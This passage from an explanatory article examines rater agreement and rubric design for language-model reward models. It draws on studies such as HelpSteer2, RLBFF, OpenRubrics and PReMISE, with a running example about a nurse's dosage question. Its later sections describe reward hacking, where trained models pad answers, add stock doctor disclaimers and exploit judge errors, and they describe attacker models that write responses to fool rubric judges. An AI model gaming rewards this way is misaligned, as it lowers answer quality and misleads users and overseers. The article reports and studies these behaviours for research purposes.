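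If every rater in the nurse's case follows the referral criterion, collecting more labels doesn't help, because no rater will choose A, the precise answer, whatever they would have preferred otherwise. The usual test on held-out labels won't reveal the mistake either, because labels made under the same rubric contain the same mistake.

A developer may have to choose between the two kinds of error. The next table compares two invented rubrics on pairs that each have one correct label. Raters using the contextual rubric make random errors 20% of the time. Raters using the literal rubric depart from it only 5% of the time, but the rubric itself favors the wrong response for one prompt in ten.

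| | Contextual rubric | Literal rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters agree | 68% | 90.5% |
| One label is correct | 80% | 86% |
| Majority of three is correct | 90% | 89% |
| Majority of five is correct | 94% | 90% |
| Majority of very many is correct | 100% | 90% |

With one label per pair, the literal rubric gives better data. With three labels the two rubrics are about equal, and with more than three the contextual rubric is better, although its raters still agree far less often. The crossover point depends on the invented figures, and the calculation assumes that contextual raters err independently. If they all picture the same typical user, they share errors too.

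Some errors fall between these extremes because they favour one kind of response, and even a modest bias can reverse the majority preference on close pairs. Suppose a fifth of the raters who prefer a short response A get tired and pick the longer B, while nobody errs in the other direction. If p is the share of raters who prefer A and e is the share of those who err, the observed share for A is (1 − e)p. When 90% prefer A, 72% of labels still favour it. When 60% prefer A, only 48% of labels do, so the order reverses and extra labels reinforce the wrong ranking in the reward model.

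### Rule judgements and attribute scores

DeepMind's Sparrow, a chatbot from 2022, was an early attempt to collect more from raters than a single preference. Raters chose between responses and also judged whether Sparrow had broken a particular rule, and the researchers trained on both kinds of label. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), Wu and colleagues had people mark specific errors within responses and concluded that this feedback produced better rewards.

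Both designs show the developer what went wrong, which a preference label doesn't. They also collect more information about each response, so an improvement over ordinary preference labels could come from that information even if the rubric didn't make any rater more consistent.

For *HelpSteer* (2023), the chip company NVIDIA had raters score each response on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The raters took a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses. The researchers preferred scores to comparisons partly because scoring takes less work. Ten responses to a prompt need ten sets of scores, but comparing every pair takes 45 judgements.

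The five-point scores in *Diverging Preferences* came from HelpSteer2, the successor to HelpSteer. Agreement was poor at first, with a weighted kappa of 0.465 for helpfulness (*HelpSteer2*, 2024). NVIDIA and its labelling contractor then clarified edge cases, such as how to judge helpfulness when the prompt is unclear and whether coherence covers earlier turns. The final kappa was 0.706.

Better guidelines may explain part of that improvement, but NVIDIA also collected up to five ratings for each response and kept only the three that agreed most. This selection raises kappa even if no rater improves. If five people answered yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, at least three would give the same answer to each question, so the three ratings kept would always agree. If heads and tails were equally common overall, kappa would rise from 0 to 1 even though the labels were still random.

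Five-point scores leave more room for disagreement among the three, so the effect would be weaker but in the same direction. The published kappa cannot show how much of the rise came from clearer guidelines. To find out, NVIDIA would have to compare all the ratings from before the clarifications with all those from after.

Dropping outlying scores can still help a reward model if those scores are mistakes, but it does harm if they came from the raters who noticed that a confident answer was false. On the nurse's question, three raters who judged literally would outvote the two who had thought about her job. With those two raters' scores dropped, the dataset would record a unanimous preference for the vague answer.

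HelpSteer3 changed the labels. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) contains people's choices between responses to general, scientific, coding and multilingual prompts, and a companion dataset contains written feedback. NVIDIA changed the prompts and the task as well as the guidelines, so comparing reward models from successive generations of HelpSteer cannot isolate the rubric's effect.

### Yes-or-no principles from written feedback

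*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a later NVIDIA project, offers a closer comparison. It started from 40,821 prompts with two responses each. Up to three people had written a short paragraph on the strengths and weaknesses of each response, and more than 7,000 people had given feedback in total.

A language model turned each paragraph of feedback into principles with a yes-or-no answer, such as "accuracy of information: yes" or "code readability: no". It had to quote the words that supported each answer, and the researchers removed principles whose quotations didn't match the feedback. They also dropped the 13.8% of principles that a response had only partly met, because annotators might mean anything from 10% to 90% by "partly".

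A much stricter filter then kept a principle only if every other person who had reviewed the response had raised something similar. This cut 1.2 million principles to about 100,000, or about 33,000 after merging those with the same meaning. If only one of three reviewers complained that the precise answer to the nurse lacked a referral, the filter would remove the complaint. It would also remove a correct finding that the dose was wrong if only one reviewer noticed the error.

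Three volunteers checked 126 of the extracted principles against the original feedback. A majority supported the extraction in 88.9% of cases, although agreement among the volunteers was moderate (Fleiss' kappa = 0.447).

The researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model to predict, yes or no, whether a response satisfies a given principle. Its reward is the log probability of "yes" minus the log probability of "no". They compared it with a Bradley-Terry model trained on preference labels for the same prompts and responses. They tested both models on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which check whether a model scores the better of two responses higher. RM-Bench varies the style of the responses to see whether it misleads the model, while JudgeBench concentrates on factual and logical correctness.

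| Training labels | Principle used in the test | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference labels | None | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Yes or no for helpfulness only | Helpfulness | 79.9 | 71.4 |
| Yes or no for many principles | Accuracy of information | 81.9 | 70.9 |
| Yes or no for many principles | Chosen for each test category | 83.6 | 76.3 |

The intermediate rows break down the 5.1-point gain on RM-Bench. Changing to yes-or-no labels for helpfulness accounts for 1.4 points, but that step also filtered the data, keeping only responses that all three annotators placed on the same side of the line. Training on many principles adds 2.0 points, and choosing a suitable principle for each category adds the last 1.7.

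On JudgeBench, most of the gain comes from that last step, telling the model what to look for in each category. Before Wang and colleagues did this, the model with many principles did slightly worse than the helpfulness model. Some of their choices are odd, such as "ethical compliance" for reasoning problems, though "correctness of answer" is reasonable for mathematics. They describe the principles as those that best fit each category, but a developer who scores ordinary responses would have to choose principles without knowing the benchmark.

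The gain on RM-Bench is also uneven. On the hard pairs, where the worse response is more polished, the model with principles scored 80.5 and the Bradley-Terry model 64.2. On the easy pairs, the Bradley-Terry model scored higher, 89.2 to 85.5. One would expect this pattern if people's preference labels favored polish, as in the example of the tired raters. Asking about accuracy separately would keep some of that bias out of the reward.

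Model size matters too. When Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with an 8-billion-parameter model, the lead shrank to 1.1 points on both RM-Bench (72.5 against 71.4) and JudgeBench (64.0 against 62.9). A small model may not understand a thousand different principles well enough to benefit from them.

The researchers varied the strictness of the consensus filter as well.

| Similarity required between reviewers' principles | Training examples | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
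|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 95,000 | 82.8 | 72.3 |
| 0.8 | 33,000 | 83.6 | 76.3 |
| 0.9 | 11,000 | 81.9 | 73.7 |

The middle filter setting, 0.8, did best. Loosening the filter nearly tripled the data but did not improve results, which suggests that the extra principles were often idiosyncratic or wrong. Tightening it left too few examples or too narrow a range. The differences are small and come from single settings, so they are better evidence for a moderate filter than for the exact value of 0.8.

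For a third test, Wang and colleagues built 487 pairs in which three people agreed that one response met a principle and the other didn't. The model that was given the principle scored 91.6, and the Bradley-Terry model, which wasn't, scored 89.5. In most of these pairs, the response that met the principle was evidently also better in general, so the test provides little evidence about what happens when a principle conflicts with overall quality.

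A language model trained using the principles won more often on Arena Hard v2, a set of difficult requests, than one trained with the Bradley-Terry rewards (55.6 against 47.5, from a starting point of 44.0). The two reward models differed in more than the rubric. The one with principles wrote out its reasoning before each verdict, while the Bradley-Terry model produced a score directly. The reasoning model took 512 hours to train on an eight-processor machine, and the Bradley-Terry model took 30.

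### Rubrics reconstructed from preferences

In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues generated rubrics from existing preference labels. They showed a language model a request with the preferred and rejected responses, and asked it for criteria that would explain the choice. The model wrote "hard rules" for requirements in the request, such as a length limit, and "principles" for general qualities, such as a consistent tone. The researchers kept a rubric only if an AI judge using it picked the preferred response.

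They used the surviving rubrics to train two small models. One writes a rubric for a new request without seeing any responses, and the other uses that rubric to choose between two responses. With 8 billion parameters each, the pair averaged 70.1 across ten tests, compared with 61.7 for the best earlier reward model of similar size. The researchers describe this lead as 8.4%, but it is 8.4 percentage points, or almost 14% of the baseline's score.

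The size of the gain over the best baseline depends on the choice of tests. Five of the ten tests measure whether a response follows explicit instructions, and they account for nearly four-fifths of the gain. On a test drawn from HelpSteer3's human preferences, the gain was only 1.8 points, from 65.2 to 67.0.

One case shows why rubrics help so much with instructions. A user asked for a vivid description of a character in fewer than two paragraphs. Two baseline models preferred the longer response, which broke the limit. The rubric listed the limit as a hard rule, and the judge rejected the longer response. A literal reading works well here because the user set the limit and meant it literally. The criterion about consulting a doctor is different because the nurse never asked for a referral.

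The comparison with earlier models doesn't isolate the rubric's effect, since those models had different training data and often a different starting model. A better comparison uses two commercial models without further training, one to write the rubric and one to judge. The judge averaged 71.3 with the rubric and 64.9 without it. But the rubric lowered the judge's score on ordinary chat from 89.6 to 79.6, and on health questions from 73.5 to 69.9. Criteria that help a judge catch a missed word limit can evidently distract it from a sound overall impression.

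Training accounts for much of the rest. The untrained 8-billion-parameter model, asked to write a rubric and apply it, averaged 57.7, 12.4 points below the trained version. Training taught the model both to write rubrics and to judge with them, so even this gap could reflect better rubrics, better judging, or both.

In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the general-domain part of the same data to train the judge and the rubric writer in turn. They rewarded the judge for recovering the recorded preference while keeping the rubric writer fixed, then rewarded the rubric writer for helping the judge do so, and repeated the cycle. The average rose from 70.1 to 74.8. This gain of 4.7 points from changing the training method is more than half the size of OpenRubrics' lead over the earlier models.

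Their results also show that scores on a single test can be unstable. Both papers list the untrained model under the same name and report similar averages for it, 57.7 and 58.9, but its score on a test of precise instructions was 8.1 in one paper and 21.9 in the other.

Neither method can correct a bad label, because both judge a rubric by whether it leads to the recorded choice. If the dataset labels the vague response to the nurse as better, a rubric that requires a referral passes OpenRubrics' filter, and one that requires a precise dose fails. *Open Rubric System* (2026) argues more generally that criteria drawn from chosen and rejected responses can inherit quirks of the choice. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics may reflect biases in the data and the models.

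Human raters also played only a limited role in this evidence. OpenRubrics used other reward models to choose the best responses for some scientific and medical prompts. It therefore shows that written criteria can help a model reproduce a mixed set of labels, not that they help people label more accurately.

### Rubrics that a model writes for itself

Rubrics from people or larger models cost money, so a developer might let the reward model write its own. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) found that this did not help on average. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models, based on Tulu 3 and Qwen3, to choose between responses, then tested them on 300 of RM-Bench's hard pairs with checklists that the base models had written.

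| Rubric given to the model | Accuracy, Tulu 3 | Accuracy, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Self-generated, picked at random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Self-generated, rated good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Self-generated, rated poor | 39.6% | 49.3% |

The average hides how much good rubrics raised accuracy and poor ones lowered it. With a poor rubric, the models were less accurate than with no rubric, and Tulu 3 did much worse than guessing. GPT-5 rated a rubric as good if it fitted the request and separated the preferred response from the rejected one, so the gains from good rubrics come partly from choosing rubrics that point to the right answer. A developer who doesn't yet know which response is preferred can't choose rubrics this way.

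Across four full benchmarks, self-generated rubrics lowered the Tulu model's average from 55.0% to 52.8% and raised the Qwen model's from 74.7% to 75.6%. Rubrics from a much larger model raised the averages to 70.4% and 78.4%, respectively. Those rubrics included a section of reasoning about the request, so the larger model may have supplied some of the solution along with the criteria.

Kawabata and Sugawara responded by training the reward model to check whether its rubric was misleading. For each training pair, they generated 16 rubrics and kept one helpful rubric, which moved the base model towards the correct choice, and one misleading rubric, which moved it away. They trained the rubric writer to favour helpful rubrics, and the judge to classify a rubric as helpful or misleading before using it. If the judge classified a rubric as misleading, it chose again without that rubric.

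This raised the averages to 58.3% for Tulu 3 and 78.5% for Qwen3. The preference labels were the same as for the model without rubrics, so better raters cannot explain the improvement. The extra computation during testing cannot explain it either, because the method stayed about two to three points ahead when the model without rubrics could vote over many attempts. However, adding the rubrics gave the method nearly three times as many training examples.

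Training the Tulu version to follow helpful rubrics improved its accuracy only when it also learned to reject misleading ones. When the researchers trained it on helpful rubrics alone, it averaged 60.9% on three of the benchmarks, compared with 61.4% for the model trained without rubrics.

The ability to reject a rubric helped most when many rubrics were bad. As the share of poor rubrics rose from 10% to 90%, the ordinary Qwen model fell from 73% to 52%, while the version that could reject rubrics fell only from 76% to 70%. When most rubrics were good, the Tulu version that could reject them did slightly worse than the ordinary one, apparently because it rejected some useful rubrics. Human raters with a "does not apply" option face the same trade-off, but these experiments involved no human raters.

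Other work on AI judges finds that the source of the rubric matters. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites an experiment in which naively generated rubrics cut GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench from 55.6% to 42.9%. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that criteria written by people for a particular request helped AI judges more than coarser rubrics or none. Generated criteria were more useful when the model was first given rubrics for similar requests, much as a human rater might use precedents.

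*Auto-Rubric* (2025) shows the rubric's effect unusually clearly because it didn't train the judge. It derived a general rubric from preference pairs and added it to the judge's instructions. A rubric derived from HelpSteer3 raised Qwen3-8B's score on RewardBench2, another test of this kind, from 74.37 to 80.91, but lowered the larger Qwen3-14B's score on RM-Bench from 87.70 to 83.15. With a rubric derived from a different dataset, UltraFeedback, Qwen3-14B scored 88.72 on RM-Bench, more than five points higher than with the HelpSteer3 rubric.

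Results for one judge may not carry over to another. The survey cites research in which rubrics from one model were consistent when that model used them but much less so across models. However, *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) suggests that carefully made criteria can transfer. It kept its rubrics fixed and changed the AI judge, and the rubrics beat a simpler baseline by 3% to 12% in all 15 combinations of five judges and three benchmarks.

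### The same pairs under two rubrics

None of these studies had people label the same pairs under two different rubrics and then trained a reward model on each set of labels. Wang and colleagues came closest, comparing two kinds of label for the same prompts and responses. But the filtering and the form of the reward model also differed, and a language model extracted one set of labels from people's free-form written feedback. Balagopalan and colleagues controlled the question people answered, but they trained classifiers on photographs and forum comments.

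The missing experiment would be fairly simple. A developer could take 10,000 pairs, randomly assign raters to a literal or a contextual rubric, and collect the same number of labels under each. The developer would have to filter both sets for agreement, or neither, because the HelpSteer2 method can easily raise kappa. The developer would then train the same base model on each set several times, since scores can vary between runs.

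The test labels should come from experts who know the user's situation and have seen neither rubric, so that the labels don't favour either model. The test set also has to be large. At about 80% accuracy, two models tested on separate sets of 500 pairs could differ by five points by chance. With 2,000 pairs each, that difference falls to about 2.5 points. Testing both models on the same pairs would usually reduce it further.

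The most useful addition would be to train each reward model on a quarter, half and all of the labels. If the contextual rubric mainly causes random errors, its reward model should keep improving with more labels. If the literal rubric is wrong for some prompts, its reward model should improve quickly and then level off, with the remaining mistakes concentrated on users like the nurse.

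## When raters agree and the rubric is still wrong

Raters judge the responses the developer gives them. Once a rubric, or a reward model built on its labels, guides training, the language model learns to produce responses that score well. A flaw that affected a few pairs in the labelling data can then spread to most of the model's answers. Researchers call this reward hacking, which *RubricArmor* (2026), drawing on earlier work, defines as raising an imperfect score while lowering the quality it is meant to measure.

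### How every answer gains a line about consulting a doctor

The precise answer to the nurse scored 8 out of 10 under the point scheme that favoured the dose, losing 2 points because it didn't recommend consulting a doctor. Adding "please consult a doctor before taking any medicine" raises the score to 10.

Many developers train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several responses to the same prompt. If the model writes eight precise answers and two include the extra sentence, the average score is 8.5. Those two score 1.5 points above average, so training makes them more likely and the other six less likely. Eventually all eight include the sentence. The criterion then no longer separates the responses, but nothing in the rubric favours removing the sentence.

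The nurse can skip the extra sentence. A parent whose child has swallowed a bottle of tablets needs to be told to call for help at once, but an answer that puts the standard sentence after three paragraphs about dosage earns the same two points. Raters who read the criterion literally would agree about both answers. A reward model trained on their labels may also score the sentence highly in answers about vitamins or running shoes, where no rater applied the criterion.

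*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a rubric for a medical exam-style question about a girl with chills, double vision and a swollen optic nerve. The rubric gives 2 of its 20 points for a medical disclaimer or advice to seek care. Two strong responses identified the condition and called it a life-threatening emergency, but both scored 18 because they lacked the disclaimer. A model trained on this rubric could earn the last two points without improving the medical content of its answers.

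### The same judges with and without the rubric

Reward hacking can come from a judge who misapplies the rubric or from a rubric that leaves something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small language model on medical and science questions, each with its own checklist, and had either a weak or a strong AI judge award the points. A panel of three stronger models then checked the results.

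With the weak judge, the model learned to exploit the judge's errors. Early in training on medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit. By the end it rejected 65%. With the strong judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The errors fell into three groups of similar size: crediting a response that met only part of a criterion, treating an implied point as stated, and accepting a related point in place of the required one.

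A better judge could not fix the rubric. On 85.8% of the medical questions, the panel, using the rubric, preferred the response from the model trained with the strong judge. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the untrained model's response on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

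Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause was what the criteria rewarded. About 90% of the points were for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% were for being correct or leaving something out. During training, the share of "include this" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Listing the facts that belong in an answer is far easier for a rubric writer than listing all the ways an answer can mislead or ramble.

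This evidence is correlational, and the researchers trained each version only once. The panel's verdicts without a rubric are not ground truth either. But no measure of agreement among judges who all used the rubric would have revealed the reversal.

### Attacking a rubric before training on it

A developer can look for such weaknesses in advance. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026), a project at Amazon, proposes four tests for a general rubric that an AI judge will apply to many prompts. The first is structure, meaning whether each criterion covers one behaviour, has a clear scope and can be scored from the response. The second is reliability, measured mainly by Krippendorff's alpha between three AI judges. The third is fit, or how well a judge using the rubric predicts which response people preferred. The fourth is resistance to manipulation.

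For the fourth test, one language model plays the attacker. It reads a criterion and writes responses meant to score well on it while defeating its purpose. A second model scores them from 0 to 10, and a third, which does not see the scores, decides whether each high-scoring response is a real exploit. The fool rate is:

fool rate = (1/N) × Σ [score of response i is at least 7] × [response i is a verified exploit]

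Each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. N is the number of attacks, which was 500 per criterion. If 300 attacks score at least 7 and the third model confirms 232 of them as exploits, the fool rate is 232/500, or 46.4%.

Roy and colleagues tested rubrics from six sources. Inverse Constitutional AI, Auto-Rubric, AutoRule, CritiQ and PReMISE's own method all derive criteria from human preference labels. AgentEval starts from a description of the task. The table gives averages over four preference datasets.

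| Source of the rubric | Structure (out of 5) | Alpha between AI judges | Fool rate | Accuracy at predicting human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 3.38 | 0.582 | 33.0% | 68.2% |
| Inverse Constitutional AI | 3.44 | 0.558 | 51.7% | 67.5% |
| PReMISE, before repairs | 4.21 | 0.531 | 46.4% | 65.0% |
| AutoRule | 2.12 | 0.513 | 50.2% | 68.2% |
| CritiQ | 4.40 | 0.358 | 43.9% | 68.1% |
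| Auto-Rubric | 3.94 | 0.319 | 29.7% | 68.7% |

No source did well on every measure, and rubrics with high agreement could still be manipulated. Inverse Constitutional AI had the second-highest alpha and the highest fool rate, while Auto-Rubric had the lowest of both. Across the six sources, alpha and the fool rate correlate at about 0.4, so the rubrics that judges applied more consistently were, if anything, easier to exploit. Six sources are too few to establish a trend.

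Roy and colleagues think precise criteria are easier to exploit because they give the attacker a clear target. If a criterion asks for claims based on evidence, the attacker can supply citations and technical vocabulary without real support. This may explain why PReMISE's rubric did worse than AgentEval's four broad criteria. It does not explain the result for Inverse Constitutional AI, whose few criteria were also very general. Auto-Rubric's fool rate may be low because its criteria rarely apply. On the one dataset where the researchers measured this, its average criterion applied to only 3% of prompts.

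The fool rates are approximate. Three people checked 42 high-scoring responses and classed 19 as exploits by majority vote. The AI verifier flagged 22, including 16 of those 19, so it probably overstates the problem slightly.

### Two repairs to the PReMISE rubric

To lower the fool rate, the researchers rewrote criteria using a fixed set of edits. One adds a "do not reward" clause, for example against bullet points that add no content. Another caps the score if the response makes a false claim, and a third restricts the criterion to prompts where it is relevant. They kept an edit only if, on separate test data, it reduced the fool rate without lowering agreement.

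These edits cut the fool rate from 46.4% to 36.0% while barely changing alpha, which went from 0.531 to 0.519. When the researchers dropped the condition on agreement, the fool rate fell further, to 29.9%, and alpha fell to 0.488. A developer who watched only alpha would have seen a small drop each time and might have rejected both revisions.

In the nurse's case, a restriction could limit the referral criterion to users without medical training. A "do not reward" clause could deny credit for a referral that doesn't say when or why the user needs a doctor. The model could then no longer earn points with a short stock sentence, but it could still learn a longer one that satisfies the clause.

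The second repair raised accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%. The original method favoured criteria on which two responses often differed, such as length, even if people preferred the longer response only about half the time. The repair instead kept criteria on which the preferred response usually scored higher. This gain mostly undid harm that the original rubric had caused. Roy and colleagues also ran the judges without a rubric, and in the five set-ups where this worked properly, accuracy averaged 68.7% without a rubric and 68.5% with the repaired one.

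The edits against manipulation left accuracy at 64.9%, and the selection for accuracy left the fool rate at 43.2%, so neither repair fixed both problems. The researchers also did not train a model on either version. A training run can generate far more than 500 responses, so a lower fool rate may not mean less reward hacking.

### Why mistakes about the best responses matter most

Accuracy on ordinary pairs can be a poor guide to what happens in training, because training shifts the model towards the responses with the highest scores. Under the standard method, the ideal result is:

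π_new(y) ∝ π_start(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

Here π_start(y) is the probability that the model gives response y before training, π_new(y) is the probability afterwards, and r(y) is the reward for y. The number β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point, so a lower β allows a bigger change. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to".

Suppose the rewards of the original model's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. After training, the top tenth of those responses make up 63% of what the model produces, and the bottom half less than 1%. If the rubric ranks every response correctly, the trained model's response beats a random response from the original model 90% of the time. That figure is still about 90% if the rubric ranks the bottom half in reverse order, but it falls to about 60% if the rubric reverses the top half instead.

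A rubric can therefore separate terrible answers from decent ones and still be a bad guide for training. *Chasing the Tail* addresses this by refining rubrics on strong responses. GPT-4.1 first writes a checklist for the prompt. An AI judge scores a pool of responses from other models, and GPT-4.1 compares the two highest-scoring responses. It then adds or rewrites criteria to distinguish them, and the cycle repeats with the new checklist.

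In the medical example, only one of the two responses that had tied on 18 points called for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. The refined rubric added this requirement, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27. It also kept the two points for a disclaimer. Comparing two responses that both lack a disclaimer gives the model no reason to question that criterion.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 health prompts with each kind of rubric, then compared its answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a finished model of the same size.

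| Rubric used in training | Wins against Qwen3-8B | HealthBench score | Correct ranking of strong pairs | Correct ranking of weak pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 21.7% | 0.300 | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| Refined once, on two good responses | 22.4% | 0.291 | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| Refined once, on two excellent responses | 26.5% | 0.316 | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Refined four times, on excellent responses | 31.4% | 0.335 | 49.2% | 68.9% |
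| Refined four times, on excellent responses from many models | 34.4% | 0.351 | 47.9% | 69.8% |

(The ranking columns count ties as wrong, so 40.3% does not mean that the draft was worse than guessing.)

Refining the rubrics mainly improved the ranking of strong pairs, and the trained models improved too. In longer runs, win rates with first-draft or once-refined rubrics collapsed after about 60 steps, although the reward kept rising. With the most refined rubrics, the decline started after about 160 steps, so refinement delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the wins, so the HealthBench scores are more independent evidence.

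### What OpenAI found in its reward models

When a reward model learns from overall preferences, the developer has no criteria to inspect. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt at OpenAI to reconstruct the criteria. The method, ARGO, trains a language model to write rubrics. An AI judge uses each rubric to compare pairs of responses, and a rubric earns a higher reward the more closely the judge's preferences match the reward model's.

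They applied ARGO to two reward models. One was trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users, and the other on those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. The rubric for the first model put relevance and concrete results ahead of accuracy, and described concrete results as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also favoured accepting the user's premise, sounding confident and being willing to guess. The rubric for the second model gave accuracy more weight and penalised invented details, long lists of options and false claims to have done things.

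The first reward model would probably have scored the precise answer to the nurse highly. It might have scored the same answer just as highly if a worried teenager had claimed to be a nurse, because it tended to treat users' claims as true. A habit can therefore be a poor training target even if it gives the right label in one case.

A third reward model, trained on people's judgements of how web pages looked, scored a page with broken buttons higher because its layout was better. The raters had not necessarily made a mistake, since they had judged appearance. But their labels didn't record whether the pages worked, which a developer would need to train a model to build websites.

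Such rubrics describe a reward model only approximately. For the first population, they reached about 76% accuracy on new pairs. A rubric can also predict a choice without giving the real reason for it. The two populations saw different prompts and responses, which may explain some of the difference between them.

As the search went on, the rubrics for the experts' model became simpler. Early versions had many overriding rules, such as a cap on the total score if a response invented a citation. Later versions dropped most of these rules, left the judge to combine the criteria, and predicted the reward model better. PReMISE's repairs, by contrast, added caps and restrictions to resist manipulation, so the best rubric for describing existing preferences may not be the safest one to train on.

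### The case for strict criteria

A developer can find a fault more easily in strict criteria than in overall judgements. If a trained model ends every answer with a referral, the developer can look up the criterion that rewards referrals, rewrite that criterion and rescore the old responses. With overall preferences, the developer would first need something like ARGO to guess what the raters had rewarded. Sodhi and colleagues leave open whether editing a reconstructed rubric and training on the edited version would stop the unwanted behaviour.

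Training without written criteria does not prevent exploitation either. *RubricArmor* recounts earlier research in which training too hard against an ordinary reward model made responses worse according to a more trusted one. *Chasing the Tail* also trained Bradley-Terry reward models on GPT-4.1's overall preferences and used them in the same training procedure. Training with the best of these produced a 30.7% win rate on health comparisons, compared with 21.7% for the first-draft rubric and 34.4% for the most refined one. The refined rubric drew on responses from 16 models and the reward model on only two, so the comparison favoured the rubric.

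*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides a more closely matched test. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical prompts, keeping the criteria and the training method fixed while changing how an AI judge's verdicts became a reward. They then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on criteria specific to each conversation, similar to those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on physicians' shared criteria, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. The researchers had kept these shared criteria out of training.

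| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Points for each criterion, added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| The same, with answers limited to half the length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Criteria in groups, with credit only if the whole group is met | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Groups rewritten with conditions that cancel the credit | 36.8 | 35.0 |

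Adding up points to compute the reward did the most damage. When asked about a baby with a fever, the model trained this way wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the referral not get lost in a long answer. The researchers had found the incentive for such answers before training began. Mentioning a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase could change it.

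The overall score did better with the same criteria, which supports giving judges some room to weigh them. But that judge still read the checklist, so the experiment does not test an overall judgement without written criteria. Every version in the table also left the model less appropriate than before training. The results also varied by subject. In science, a single overall score recovered little of the loss, while in writing, the model improved even when the points were added up.

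Grouping criteria stops a model from making up for a missed emergency with easy points, but it also lets a bad criterion cancel everything else in its group. If the developer puts the dose, the lower limits and the referral in one group, the precise answer to the nurse gets no points for any of them because it misses the referral.

Researchers are testing other corrections. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, so the model never trains on the same rubric twice. It measures exploitation by comparing the training judge with a stronger one. This comparison can expose a judge's errors but may miss a bad criterion that both judges apply correctly. *MetaRubric* (2026) deletes the passage that earned a point and has the judge score the response again. If the response still earns the point, the judge was rewarding something other than the required content.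 A developer could run the same check on human raters.

*Eat Your Precision* (2026) changes the reward so that padding lowers it. An AI judge divides each response into small units, and precision is the share of units that are both correct and necessary. The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of precision and coverage, so it stays low if either is low. With equal weights, a response with 90% coverage and 30% precision scores 0.45, while one with 70% coverage and 80% precision scores about 0.75. This could remove the stock referral from the nurse's answer while keeping it for the parent, but only if the judge considers who is asking when deciding which units are necessary.
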